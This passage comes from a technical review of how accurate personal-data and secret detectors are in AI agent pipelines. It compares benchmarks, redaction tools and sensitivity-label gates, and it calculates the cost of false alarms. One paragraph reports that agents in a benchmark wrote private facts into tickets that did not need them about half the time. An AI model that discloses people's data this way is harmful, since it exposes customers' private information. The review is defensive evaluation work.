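| 50% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

For every 1,000 tokens labeled as personal data in SPY, the original filter missed about 205 and wrongly flagged about 1,125 others. Training on 1% of the texts, at most 87 of SPY's 8,688, cut the false alarms to about 110 but the misses only to 129. A model probably can't learn what phone numbers look like from so few texts, but it seems able to learn whose phone numbers are labeled as personal data.

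*SPY* (Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov, 2025) uses an unusually narrow definition of personal data, counting only details about the person who wrote the text. A language model wrote the questions and included the writer's name, address and other details. It then added names, links and numbers unrelated to the writer. If a patient writes, "I'm Dana Whitfield, and Dr. Patel's office at 212-555-0188 won't call me back," a recognizer that reports both names and the phone number is right about the patient's name and wrong about the other two details.

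Presidio doesn't make this distinction. In the tests by Savkin and colleagues, it found about 80% of the writers' names, but only 17% to 18% of the names it reported belonged to writers. When they trained DeBERTa, a compact language model, on one subject and tested it on the other, it reached 87% precision and 89% to 93% recall on names. A model can therefore learn the distinction, at least for texts from the same generator.

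Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, on 3,592 of SPY's medical questions, and it reached an F1 of only 48%. Uppala made three passes through the training data, whereas OpenAI got its best result with 10% of the data on the 39th pass. The smaller number of passes may explain part of the difference in results.

A company might well want its gate to protect the doctor's number too, in which case some of SPY's false alarms would be correct findings. SPY is also a weak test of yes-or-no sensitivity labels. Its texts contain six or seven of the author's details on average, so nearly all of them deserve a label, and a recognizer with 41% precision would still label most of them correctly. A company needs a test that includes harmless tickets to learn how often a recognizer labels them as sensitive.

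### One model, three sets of scores

Three studies tested the same Privacy Filter on SPY without further training, but scored it differently. OpenAI scored it token by token. Uppala counted a finding as correct only if it started and ended in exactly the right place. Zaratiana and colleagues, who were comparing the filter with their own GLiNER2-PII, also required the finding to have the right type.

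| What counts as correct | Texts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token | Both subjects | 41% | 80% | 54.5% |
| Exact start and end | Legal | 31% | 81% | 45% |
| Exact start and end | Medical | 32% | 82% | 46% |
| Exact start and end, right type | Legal | 25% | 64% | 36% |
| Exact start and end, right type | Medical | 27% | 67% | 39% |

The lowest scores come from only 100 texts per subject, but a drop of 15 to 17 points in recall is too large to be due to chance. A more likely cause is the fixed mapping that Zaratiana and colleagues used to translate each model's types into SPY's. SPY has separate types for names and usernames, but Privacy Filter has one category for both. If the mapping turns everything in that category into a name, each username the filter finds counts as both a false alarm and a miss.

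The numbers fit this explanation closely. According to Savkin and colleagues, usernames make up about 21% of the authors' details in the legal texts and 19% in the medical ones. Removing those shares from the correct findings in Uppala's test lowers recall to 64% and 66% and precision to 25% and 26%, almost exactly what Zaratiana and colleagues report. A single entry in a mapping could therefore produce the whole gap, though this doesn't prove that their mapping works this way.

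The choice also affects how the models compare. GLiNER2-PII has a separate type for usernames, so it would lose no points. In the test by Zaratiana and colleagues, it leads Privacy Filter by 11 points on legal texts and 8 on medical ones. If Uppala's scores for Privacy Filter are used instead, the same GLiNER2-PII results lead by only about 2 points and less than 1. Scores from different papers therefore can't be used to rank two recognizers, even on the same benchmark. For a gate with a single sensitivity label, reporting a username as a name would not be an error.

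### What the benchmarks mark as personal data

The annotations in a benchmark can be wrong or debatable too. OpenAI cleaned PII-Masking-300k with fixed rules before measuring the 96% F1. It then had a language model review data that the filter had reported but the benchmark hadn't marked. According to the model card, the reviewer judged about 10,000 of these findings to be correct, and people who checked 100 of them agreed every time. No longer counting them as errors raised F1 to 97%. OpenAI didn't correct the score for data that the benchmark had marked but the filter hadn't reported, because people agreed with the reviewer only 85% of the time there.

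Hsu and Berlin (2026) found much larger problems in a newer collection from AI4Privacy, the publisher of PII-Masking-300k. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, they wrote detailed definitions for 12 types of data and had a language model annotate the texts again. For example, a number counted as a passport number only if the context made that clear. For five types, including passport and credit card numbers, 59% to 86% of the positive examples were positive only under the original annotations. One of them reads "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which the original annotations mark as containing a passport number.

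When both sets of annotations marked a string as one of these types, a word naming the type appeared in 54% of the texts, compared with 0.24% when only the original annotations did. The new annotations are open to dispute, since two other language models agreed with them on only 68% and 72% of a sample of these disagreements. Still, a recognizer that scores well on the original annotations must flag many strings that merely look like ID numbers, and an agent's tool results contain many such strings.

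The new annotations of Nemotron-PII, a dataset from NVIDIA, mostly added labels. About 29% of the positive examples for IP addresses were new, and nearly all of these were addresses inside URLs that the original annotations had marked only as URLs. Hsu and Berlin also trained a small recognizer on their definitions. It had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons with larger models under the new annotations and in 9 of 14 under the original ones.

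The lowest scores come from *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026), which combined ten public collections and tested eight existing systems. None reached an F1 of 14%. But about a quarter of the marked items in the test are financial terms from company filings, such as revenue and assets, which no personal-data recognizer should flag. *PIIBench* also gives Presidio a score of zero for IP addresses and lists them as a type Presidio doesn't cover. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) found that Presidio detected every IP address in its texts, so the zero probably comes from the mapping between Presidio's labels and the benchmark's.

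*Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity* (Jha, 2026), a later paper by the same author, corrects an error in how the first version of the benchmark read one of its sources. On the corrected benchmark, the best existing system scores 17%, and Presidio falls from first place to third. A version of DeBERTa trained on the benchmark scores 65%, which suggests that the existing systems did badly largely because they had learned other definitions and types of personal data.

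Tyagi and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on the corrected PIIBench, scoring it by character. With its usual settings, the filter had 78% precision but only 21% recall. After they tuned its threshold on other PIIBench texts, recall rose to 63% and precision fell to 44%. The filter had therefore detected some sign of personal data in much of the text it didn't report. Uppala describes Privacy Filter as favoring recall over precision, which is true on SPY, but on PIIBench its usual settings give higher precision than recall.

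### Clues before and after a value

OpenAI tested how much Privacy Filter depends on the surrounding words by generating three sets of about 1,200 short English texts. In the first, words such as "my home landline number" came just before the value. In the second, they came just after it, and the third contained only the value. The model card reports recall for each category:

| Category | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
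|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Names | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Account numbers | 100% | 92% | 80% |
| Web addresses | 94% | 87% | 84% |
| Phone numbers | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Dates | 89% | 50% | 22% |
| Secrets | 71% | 42% | 36% |
| Street addresses | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| All categories | 86% | 71% | 58% |

Email addresses hardly need a clue, because their format is distinctive. A date with no clue could be a birthday or a delivery date, so some of the misses in the last column are unavoidable. Reporting every date would cause many false alarms. The misses on street addresses are more worrying, because the filter missed more than half of them even when the text had just introduced an address.

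The filter is also much more likely to miss personal data when the clue comes after the data than when it comes before, even though the filter processes text in both directions. For example, it is much more likely to miss the phone number in "212-555-0143 is my cell" than in "my cell is 212-555-0143".

The order matters most when a tool returns a single value, such as one customer's phone number from a database. A program that adds the column name should therefore put it before the value.

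### Languages, names and regions

Privacy Filter's F1 was between 91% and 93% in each of the six languages of PII-Masking-300k. On texts OpenAI generated in 13 other languages, F1 was 76% in Hausa and between 85% and 93% in the rest, including Arabic, Russian and Hindi.

Another of OpenAI's tests shows a larger gap between English and other languages, but its size is unclear. When a clue came before the value, recall was between 72% and 82% in eleven other languages. The model card compares this with 96% for English, but its table of clues lists 86% for what appears to be the same set of 1,181 English texts. Recall was therefore somewhere between 4 and 24 points higher in English than in the other languages.

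Uppala reports far worse results on MultiCoNER, a benchmark of names in encyclopedic text. The filter's F1 was 40% in English, 7% in Portuguese, 4% in Farsi and 3% in Ukrainian. Uppala advises against using it for non-Latin scripts, although it scored higher in Hindi, which uses a non-Latin script, than in French or Spanish. But the filter's category covers only private persons, and encyclopedic text mostly names public figures, so the filter should ignore many of these names. That can't easily explain why it scored so much higher in English than in Portuguese, so part of that gap may reflect a real difference in accuracy. The results are still weak evidence of how well the filter finds customers' names in support tickets.

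Uppala also tested customer-support messages, which are closer to what a support assistant reads. In English, the filter had 84% recall and 46% precision. F1 was 98% for email addresses and 92% for phone numbers, but 39% for names and 30% for street addresses. Uppala concludes that engineers should expect "false-positive rates" of 40% to 55%. This range is the share of findings that are wrong, so it doesn't measure how many harmless messages would get a label.

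XLM-RoBERTa outscored Privacy Filter on support messages after Uppala trained it on only 100 annotated messages in each of three languages. Its F1 rose to 76% in French, 83% in German and 76% in Spanish, while Privacy Filter, without further training, scored between 60% and 65%. Uppala describes a more lenient matching rule for XLM-RoBERTa than for Privacy Filter, so part of the gain may come from the scoring.

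There is less evidence on how well recognizers work for particular groups of people. According to the model card, the filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, but the card gives no recall figures by region or background. Uppala's low F1 scores for names don't show whether the filter misses some groups' names more often, because F1 combines missed names with harmless names that the filter reported. A fair test would put names from different groups into the same sentences and compare recall, which none of these studies does.

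Number formats also differ by country. Hsu and Berlin found that their annotating model missed a number in a French sentence that matched the Swiss social security format. The sentence gave no other clue, so only someone who knew the format could have recognized the number. Their recognizer was trained on annotations made in the same way, so it may have the same gap.

### Messy text

People writing to a support desk often skip punctuation, misspell words or mix languages. Zafar and Nowaczyk compared recognizers on 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones with seven kinds of irregularity, including typos, abbreviations and run-on sentences. They tested Presidio, the spaCy model it uses to find names, and Qwen2.5-3B, a small general language model. A detection counted as correct if it had the right type and overlapped the marked data.

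Every system did worse on the messy texts, though not dramatically. F1 fell from 82% to 76% for Presidio, from 76% to 69% for spaCy and from 92% to 85% for Qwen. The changes in recall varied more by type:

| Type | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 97% | 95% | 73% | 78% |
| Email addresses | 100% | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| Phone numbers | 80% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
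| Social Security numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Credit card numbers | 90% | 70% | 100% | 54% |
| Places | 73% | 46% | 94% | 47% |

Some of these failures would not affect a yes-or-no label. Qwen often reported credit card numbers as Social Security numbers, and it included cities in the street address instead of listing them separately, but it still detected the sensitive text in both cases. Presidio's missed card numbers are more serious because its patterns didn't match them at all.

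The drop for places may also be exaggerated. Zafar and Nowaczyk filled their texts with invented cities such as "Kellieborough" that no model could have been trained on. They built the 560 messy texts from only 56 templates, so a recognizer that fails on one text tends to fail on all ten made from the same template.

Two other errors matter more for a gate. The software couldn't read Qwen's output for 14 of the messy texts (2.5%), and a system that fails open would leave those texts unlabeled. Presidio found every birth date, but only 49% of the birth dates it reported were correct, partly because it mistook numbers such as 6574 for dates. So a harmless ticket with a four-digit error code could be labeled as sensitive.

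OpenAI tested more unusual formatting, with about 1,200 texts in nine styles. Recall averaged about 78% over the texts and ranged from 63% to 98% across styles. Precision averaged about 65% and ranged from 27% to 95%. Some such formatting is unintentional, since software often splits long web addresses across lines. In one example in the model card, the filter labeled two pieces of a split address as people's names.

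### Tests of whole texts

*Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) tested how well each detector decides whether a whole text contains personal data, which is closer to what a gate needs. The texts were answers from six language models, together with the step-by-step reasoning that preceded them. Each prompt contained a made-up detail, such as a phone number, and asked the model to recall it. The score weighted credit card and Social Security numbers nine times as heavily as names and job titles.

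| Detector | Recall | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple patterns | 41% | 63% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 32% | 31% |
| GLiNER2 | 56% | 84% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini as judge | 49% | 68% |
| Claude Opus as judge | 85% | 74% |

Claude Opus found the most personal data overall, but GLiNER2 did better on the most sensitive types. The patterns were much cruder than Presidio's. One treated a hyphen as the sign of a Social Security number, so their score is little evidence of how a well-built pattern recognizer would perform.

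The best detector also depended on which model had written the text. Claude Opus scored over 99% on text from Llama and Mixtral but only 26% on text from DeepSeek-R1, where the simple patterns did best with 64%. GLiNER2 was steadier, scoring between 62% and 98%. Ahrend and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 rewords the data during its long reasoning in ways that are harder to detect. A detector that works on one model's writing may therefore fail on another's, which is a risk for companies whose agents read one another's notes.

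A more direct test of redaction is whether anyone can still identify the person afterwards. Tyagi and colleagues used Privacy Filter to mask 200 biographical transcripts, then had an automated attacker try to identify the person in each. With the filter's usual settings, the attacker succeeded in 52% of cases. When a large language model rewrote the whole transcript instead, the attacker succeeded in only 5% to 7% of cases, but the text changed more and the process cost over 150 times as much.

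## How accurate are detectors on the data that agents handle?

Most of the tests so far used source code or text in full sentences. An agent's tools also return database rows, log lines, web addresses and JSON, a format that pairs field names with values. Dana's details could take any of these invented forms:

| Form | Example | What makes detection harder |
|---|---|---|
| Database cell | `2125550143` | No separators and no words nearby |
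| Web address | `/customers/dana-whitfield/orders` | No capital letters and no sentence |
| Log entry | `hdr=ZGFuYS53aGl0ZmllbGRAZXhhbXBsZS5jb20=` | Base64 hides the email address |
| Split fields | `"user": "dana.whitfield", "host": "example.com"` | Neither part is an email address |
| Free-text field | `"note": "out Tuesdays for chemo"` | No name, number or fixed format |

The last form is common because agents write such notes themselves. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents business tasks and specified which tools needed which private facts. When a fact didn't belong in a ticket, the agents included it anyway about 51% of the time, compared with 35% for messages that handed work to another team. An agent that later opens such a ticket receives a structured record whose most sensitive content may be a sentence in the notes field.

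Researchers have studied structured data much less than text, according to *Detection of Personal Data in Structured Datasets Using a Large Language Model* (2025). Newer methods for tables combine a column's name with the values in its cells.

### Missing context and encoded values

Detectors lose the most accuracy on names when the surrounding sentence is missing. In *Hardening x402*, Stantchev (2026) tested Presidio on the web addresses and short descriptions that agents send when they pay for online services. The 2,000 synthetic records contained 875 pieces of personal data. Presidio found every email address, Social Security number, card number and international bank account number, and 97% of phone numbers, but only 55% of names. It generally recognized full names in descriptions but missed forms such as `john-smith` in a web address.

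The 55% figure depends heavily on the test material, since Stantchev used only eleven forms of names and chose several of them because they were difficult. Stantchev suggests splitting web addresses at hyphens, underscores and dots before scanning, but did not test this.

A scanner can also lose context when a tool returns a file in pieces. In another of Mishra's tests, TruffleHog detected 67% of credentials that stood alone, 83% when the matching secret was in the same file, 83% in a realistic settings file, and all of them when a file contained several credentials. If an agent reads an AWS key ID in one call and the secret key in the next, a scanner that checks each result separately never receives both together.

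Some secrets on a web page appear only after the browser runs the page's code. An agent that uses a browser reads the finished page, so a scanner that receives only the source code may miss secrets that the agent has read. *SecretSifter* (2026) reports that its scanner can catch these secrets because it inspects the running page. On 198 real credentials, the scanner again found more than twice as many as TruffleHog, but outsiders can't repeat the test because the credentials are confidential.

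Decoding helps detectors find some disguised values. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) disguised personal data in ten ways, including Base64 and look-alike letters. Their detector, which decodes Base64 before it looks for patterns, reported something in nine of the ten cases. It failed only when they split a value across several fields, because it examined each field separately.

Scanned paperwork gives a more encouraging result, and the data are real. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a public collection of 400,000 old business documents, such as résumés, invoices and employment forms. On 1,773 documents that people had annotated, the paper measured how often four detectors found a Social Security number in a document that contained one:

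| Detector | Recall by document |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 97% |
| Google's DLP service | 93% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 77% |
| Microsoft Azure's language service | 70% |

This is close to what a sensitivity label requires, because it counts documents instead of individual values. The results for other types of data were worse. None of the four detectors covered seven of the eleven sensitive types that the annotators recorded, and none could distinguish a home address from an employer's address.

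The annotators found sensitive personal data in 4.0% of the collection. They chose not to count names, which appear throughout in letterheads and signatures and are mostly harmless. A recognizer that reports every name would therefore label a large share of these documents as sensitive.

### Recall in seven channels

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, measured detection in groups of agents that work together. They used 485 corporate, financial, medical and legal scenarios from *AgentLeak* (2026), a privacy benchmark for such groups. They recorded seven channels: final answers, messages between agents, tool arguments (the values an agent passes to a tool), tool outputs, shared memory, logs, and files the agents produced. A language model wrote the agents' messages, but a fixed simulation supplied the tool outputs, so these outputs may be tidier than data from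 live services.

The detector has three tiers. The first uses patterns, checksums and name recognition. The second is GLiNER, which covers types of data that lack reliable patterns. The third is a language model that looks for information expressed in ordinary sentences, such as a pending lawsuit.

Ogundoyin and Ikram developed the detector on 80 scenarios and kept the other 405 for the final test. Before they tuned it, recall on the 80 scenarios varied widely with the kind of value:

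| Kind of value | Examples | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive by value | Names, addresses | 731 of 860 | 85% |
| Sensitive by format | Account numbers, birth dates | 1,023 of 1,571 | 65% |
| Sensitive only in context | Diagnoses, legal strategies | 299 of 831 | 36% |
| All | | 2,053 of 3,262 | 63% |

Recall also depended on the channel. For format-sensitive values alone, it was:

| Channel | Recall |
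|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 85% |
| Logs | 84% |
| Files produced | 79% |
| Final answers | 74% |
| Tool outputs | 72% |
| Writes to shared memory | 41% |
| Tool arguments | 39% |

The two lowest rows are for the most structured channels, where a value sits in its own field with no sentence around it. The channels may also contain different mixes of identifiers, such as phone numbers and account numbers, so structure might not explain the whole gap.

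The row for tool outputs is the most relevant to sensitivity labels. The row for tool arguments applies to the alternative of scanning an email as the agent sends it. If the difference between 72% for tool outputs and 39% for tool arguments holds up on real data, it favors scanning data when it arrives. When the agents ran on eight software frameworks, these two channels had the highest disclosure rates of the seven, so leaks are common in tool arguments, where detection is weakest.

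Many of the misses were local phone numbers. After Ogundoyin and Ikram added a recognizer for their format, recall on those numbers rose from 20% to 99%. Together with other fixes, this raised overall recall from 63% to 67% and recall on format-sensitive values from 65% to 73%. Nearly all of the roughly 120 additional findings were format-sensitive values, so tuning did almost nothing for values that are sensitive only in context. The gains were also measured on the same scenarios used for tuning. A company whose phone numbers have another format would need another recognizer.

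### False alarms from structure

An automatic estimate put the detector's precision before tuning at only 15.7%. But the estimate counted a finding as false whenever it fell outside the values that the study was tracking, even if it was sensitive. When Ogundoyin and Ikram inspected 40 of these supposedly false findings, 35% turned out to contain sensitive content from other fields. If that sample is representative, precision was about

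0.157 + 0.35 × (1 − 0.157) = 0.45.

With so small a sample, anything from about 34% to 58% is plausible.

In most of the remaining errors, the detector mistook field labels for the values they describe or reported agent names such as "A1" and "A2" as personal data. Zafar and Nowaczyk found a different pattern in messy prose, where Presidio's recall fell from 89% to 78% but its precision barely changed. Structured data can cause false alarms as well as misses. If a detector mistakes a tool's field label for personal data, every record from that tool gets a false sensitivity label, including the empty ones.

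Ogundoyin and Ikram fixed both faults without lowering recall. A company could do the same by running the detector on a few results from each of its tools, since field labels change much less often than the data.

### Information that is sensitive only in context

The 36% recall on context-sensitive values comes from the first two tiers of the detector. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested the third tier, a language model, on 60 examples. It found 39 of 40 disclosures and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless texts. The 40 disclosures included some values that the earlier tiers had found and some they had missed. The result is promising, but the test was very small, and its results are compatible with recall as low as 87% and a false-positive rate as high as 16%.

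A larger sample suggests that false alarms are rare. On 299 human-labeled texts that exact matching couldn't settle, the same model found 30 of 32 disclosures and wrongly flagged 3 of 267 harmless texts. It reports a disclosure when its score reaches 0.5. At 0.72, the threshold *AgentLeak* used, recall on this sample would have dropped to 81%.

In this larger test, however, the model checked whether the text revealed one particular protected value. A company scanning a new ticket has a harder task because it doesn't know in advance what the ticket might reveal.

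In the final test, however, 56% of context-sensitive values still reached unauthorized recipients after the complete system had processed the messages. One likely reason is that the language-model tier reads messages, logs, final answers and some of the content in memory and files, but not tool arguments or tool outputs. A company therefore couldn't use this tier, as built, to label tool results.

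*REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, also found a large gap between pattern-based detectors and language models. Presidio found 7% of the items in the most sensitive category, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio found 2% of the details that a text mentioned only partially.

The sensitivity categories in *REDACT* are uncertain. Agreement on items' sensitivity was 90.5%, but the reported agreement statistic (a kappa of 0.25) implies that chance alone would have produced about 87%. The benchmark is evidence that language models find more than Presidio does, but it is weaker evidence that they find the most sensitive items in particular.

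Instead of a language model, a detector can use a list of revealing words, which takes less computation. Li and Xu give the example of a weather request that contains the name of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital. The name suggests that the user has cancer, although it isn't personal data by itself. Their detector checks text against a list of such places and of revealing phrases such as "bankruptcy attorney". In their main test, this stage added only 4 findings to the 460 from patterns and entity extraction, so a list seems to cover few of the ways people reveal something indirectly. The complete detector also reported personal data in 4 of 20 harmless scenarios.

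Li and Xu also ran three widely used detectors on the arguments of 73 tool calls. Presidio reported an average of 4.7 items per call, Google's service 4.4 and Amazon Comprehend 3.3. Li and Xu's own detector reported 6.3 without a name-recognition model and 8.6 with one. These counts don't show which detector was most accurate, because false alarms also raise the count.

### From missed values to disclosures

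Ogundoyin and Ikram built their detector into a system called RECONS, which also checks who is about to receive each value. If the recipient is allowed to have the value, RECONS leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it encrypts, replaces, rewrites or removes it. In the 405 held-out scenarios, sensitive values occurred 34,581 times where they needed protection and 303 times where the recipient was allowed to have them.

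| Treatment | Protected values still disclosed | Authorized values preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | See below |
| Presidio, removing every finding | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS left 10,116 protected values exposed, and its detector had missed 9,657 of them (95.5%). Those misses amount to 28% of all the values that needed protection, so better decisions about who may receive a value, or better ways of disguising it, could not have brought disclosure below 28%. Blanket redaction, which removes every value the detector finds regardless of recipient, disclosed almost exactly that share.

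*AgentLeak* reports a much better result for a similar combination. In its test with one agent framework, Presidio and a language-model judge together caught every leaked item with each of the five model families the agents used. But RECONS's detector found only 69% of the values that needed protection in scenarios from the same benchmark, so a perfect score in one setup is weak evidence of how well detectors will work in another.

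The difference between 94.1% and 20.5% is less certain than the disclosure figures because it rests on 303 values and the two methods differ mainly in 10 of the 405 scenarios. The study's variations also suggest that the recipient check contributed little to this difference. A simpler version that used a fixed list of permitted fields and ignored the recipient preserved all the authorized values and disclosed 29.8% of the protected ones. Most of the advantage over blanket redaction therefore seems to come from having a list of permissions, which the benchmark supplied.

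The paper reports that 0% of authorized values were preserved with no treatment, although leaving the text alone should preserve all of them. The measure probably doesn't apply to the no-treatment row.

The study uses its own detector to measure what remains. The measuring version is given each protected value and looks for exact copies first, so it can count plain values that RECONS missed. For rewritten text, though, RECONS and the measurement depend on the same language model. If the model misses a paraphrase that still reveals a secret, RECONS sends it and the study counts the secret as protected. The true disclosure rate for context-sensitive values could therefore be higher than 56%.

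Ogundoyin and Ikram found one such weakness themselves. The model had accepted some rewritten texts that still contained the protected value word for word, so they added a test for exact copies. A second model, from a different developer, agreed with the first on 96.7% of the human-labeled sample. Their agreement makes a serious bias less likely, but the sample didn't consist of rewritten texts.

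### Redacting a whole trace

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, studied traces that a company shares with an engineer to diagnose a fault. The engineer may need to know that the agent opened the wrong customer's records, but not who the customer is. They ran three synthetic data-processing workflows 240 times with invented customers, applied several kinds of redaction to the traces, and then used a program to search for the customer named in the request. The program had a list of the 32 possible customers and could decode common formats.

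| Treatment of the trace | Customer's full identifier remains | Customer is the only best match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 of 240 | 65 of 240 |
| Scrubadub, another open-source tool | 240 of 240 | 153 of 240 |
| Presidio, default settings | 235 of 240 | 202 of 240 |
| Removing fields known to hold identities | 226 of 240 | 221 of 240 |
| Five hand-written patterns | 163 of 240 | 225 of 240 |
| Keeping only counts and similar metadata | 0 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

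Xu and colleagues deliberately made identities hard to detect by putting them inside a web address, encoding them in Base64, splitting them across fields, or spelling out "at" and "dot". The 235 therefore doesn't estimate how often Presidio fails on ordinary traces. The traces also contained account IDs made of 32 hexadecimal digits. The five hand-written patterns covered these IDs and did better than Presidio, so the lack of a type for them may explain part of Presidio's result. All of these forms occur in real software, but the study can't show how often.

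The last column shows that partial redaction can, surprisingly, make the customer named in the request easier to single out. An untreated trace usually mentions several customers, so the program often can't tell which one the request named. Partial redaction tends to remove the other customers' details but leave the requested customer's encoded identifier.

Removing the fields that hold identities fails for a similar reason: agents copy identifiers elsewhere. In a separate test with a small language model as the agent, 127 of 144 traces still exposed the customer after those fields were removed, through the model's explanations, tool arguments and tool responses.

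Some of the identifying information was in row counts, which a text recognizer couldn't mark. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could use these counts to identify the requested customer in 97 of the 240 traces, whichever treatment the company used. In one version of the export, removing selected counts stopped this attack.

Redaction also removed information that the engineer needed. Xu and colleagues wrote a diagnostic program that repaired all 210 faulty runs from the untreated traces, but only 184 after redaction with Presidio and 140 after redaction with the five patterns. The diagnostic program repaired all 210 when the company instead replaced each identity, including its encoded forms, with a consistent pseudonym. The search program then found no customers, but Xu and colleagues had designed the pseudonyms to cover the forms it searched for.

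### When a missed value still leaves the right label

A missed value leaves a redaction incomplete, but the sensitivity label can still be correct if the detector finds another sensitive value in the same tool result.

In the figures from Xu and colleagues, Presidio left the requested customer exposed in 235 traces. But after redaction, the number of traces in which this customer was the only best match rose from 65 to 202. Redaction can cause that only by removing text that matched other customers, so Presidio must have found identifying text in at least 137 traces. A label on the whole trace would have been correct in all of these, and probably in many more, even though the redaction failed in nearly every case.

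Labeling each tool result correctly is harder than labeling a whole session. Suppose the assistant opens Dana's ticket and then reads a log whose only personal data is her email address in Base64. The recognizer labels the ticket but misses the address in the log. If the ticket's label covers the whole session, the gate still stops an email to the contractor. If each result has its own label, or a second agent reads only the log, the gate can let the address through.

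The note about Dana's chemotherapy is less likely to go unlabeled, because its record will usually also contain a name or phone number.

Neither Ogundoyin and Ikram nor Xu and colleagues report how many tool results contained sensitive data but had no detector findings. A company can measure this on its own data by having people check a sample of the results that its detector left unlabeled.

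## Which detection errors matter most?

Suppose the assistant reads a server log whose only sensitive content is a working API key, and the scanner misses the key. If the assistant then writes only to colleagues, the miss does no harm. It matters only if no other finding sets the label and the assistant later sends the key to someone who may not have it. The expected cost of a miss is roughly

P(no other finding sets the label) × P(a leak follows) × harm of the leak.

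A false label does harm in another way. If the scanner mistakes a code-change ID for a key, the gate blocks every later email to an outsider, although none of them would leak anything. The cost is roughly

number of legitimate emails still to come × cost of blocking one.

A detection error on the first result of a session can stop most of the work, while the same error on the last result does no harm. Precision and recall count every error equally, so they don't measure how much harm each one does.

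### How many labels are wrong

If 5% of tool results contain sensitive data, and a detector labels 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones, then 1,000 results produce 45 correct labels and about 47 false ones, so 49% of the labels are right. Raising recall to 100% would increase this share to 51%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would increase it to 83%.

These error rates are typical of a fairly good detector. On 1,000 excerpts from agents' traces, the full detector in *AgentLeak*, which combines exact matching, patterns and a language model, had 93% recall and a 4.8% false-positive rate. Its precision was 95%, but only because about half of the excerpts contained a leak. If 5% had contained one, the same error rates would have given a precision of 51%. Without the language model, the false-positive rate was 0.2%, but recall was 18%.

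### False labels over a session

When a label persists, one false positive restricts the rest of the session. If a detector has a 5% false-positive rate and an assistant reads 20 harmless results, the chance of at least one false label is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At a 1% rate, the chance is 18%.

The timing of the emails matters too. If the assistant writes to an outsider after every fourth harmless result, the gate blocks each email with these probabilities:

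| Email sent after | Blocked at a 5% false-positive rate | Blocked at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 results | 19% | 4% |
| 8 results | 34% | 8% |
| 12 results | 46% | 11% |
| 16 results | 56% | 15% |
| 20 results | 64% | 18% |
| Average number blocked, out of 5 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

A false label on any of the first four results blocks all five emails, while a false label on any of the last four blocks only the final email. If each label expired after the next email, the gate would block 0.9 emails on average at the 5% rate, less than half as many as when labels persist.

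Real sessions also contain some sensitive results. If each result has a 5% chance of being sensitive, independently of the others, 64% of 20-result sessions contain at least one. The detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would label 86% of all sessions, and 73% of those labels would be right. Session labels are right more often than labels on single results, but the assistant could still email outsiders at the end of only one session in seven.

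### The same problem in intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) presents a similar calculation for software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. The example is a small site that records a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from two attempted break-ins. If the software detected all 20 and wrongly flagged about one in 100,000 harmless entries, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it still detected all 20 but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless entries, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

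The detection rate matters much less than the false-alarm rate. If the software detected 70% of the attack entries instead of all of them, the share of alarms that are real would fall only from 67% to 58% at the lower false-alarm rate. Axelsson concludes that false alarms are the limiting factor for such systems, and doubts that any detector could keep them rare enough. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma for whoever receives the alarms: acting on all of them is costly, but ignoring them makes the detector useless.

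An agent's detector has an easier task than the one in Axelsson's example, because a 5% base rate is 2,500 times as high. With 90% recall and a 2.4% false-positive rate, two-thirds of its labels would be right. But when a label persists, the chance of carrying a false one grows with the number of results checked. To keep that chance below 5%, the false-positive rate can be at most 0.26% for 20 harmless results and 0.026%, or about one in 3,900, for 200.

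Axelsson's argument is about whether an alarm is believable, not which errors do the most harm. When attacks are very rare, the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, even if the detector never detects anything. In the agent example, only 0.55% of the unlabeled results contain sensitive data, but that is still five or six in every thousand, and one of them may contain the password to the customer database.

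### Why repeated reads help so little

When an agent reads several similar results, the detector has several chances to set the label, but its misses tend to repeat from one result to the next, just as they do within a single result. In Mishra's test, TruffleHog always found six of the ten types of key and never found the other four. If a session contains five lone keys of one type, and each type is equally likely, such a scanner misses all five 40% of the time. If its misses were independent, it would miss all five only 1% of the time. Reading the same log twice doesn't help, since a pattern scanner returns the same findings both times.

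A detector can catch data it missed earlier if a later result presents the data differently. A recognizer may miss a phone number in a database cell but find it in a sentence that begins "my cell is".

False alarms repeat in the same way. *AgentLeak* gives the example of ticket number TIC-987-65-4321, which contains digits in the format of a US Social Security number. Suppose such ticket numbers cause all of a detector's false alarms, and tickets make up 5% of the harmless results that a company's agents read. Averaged over all tools, the false-positive rate is 5%, but the support assistant opens a ticket at the start of every task, so the gate would block all of its emails to outsiders. An assistant that never opens a ticket would get no false labels.

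### When a label is worth setting

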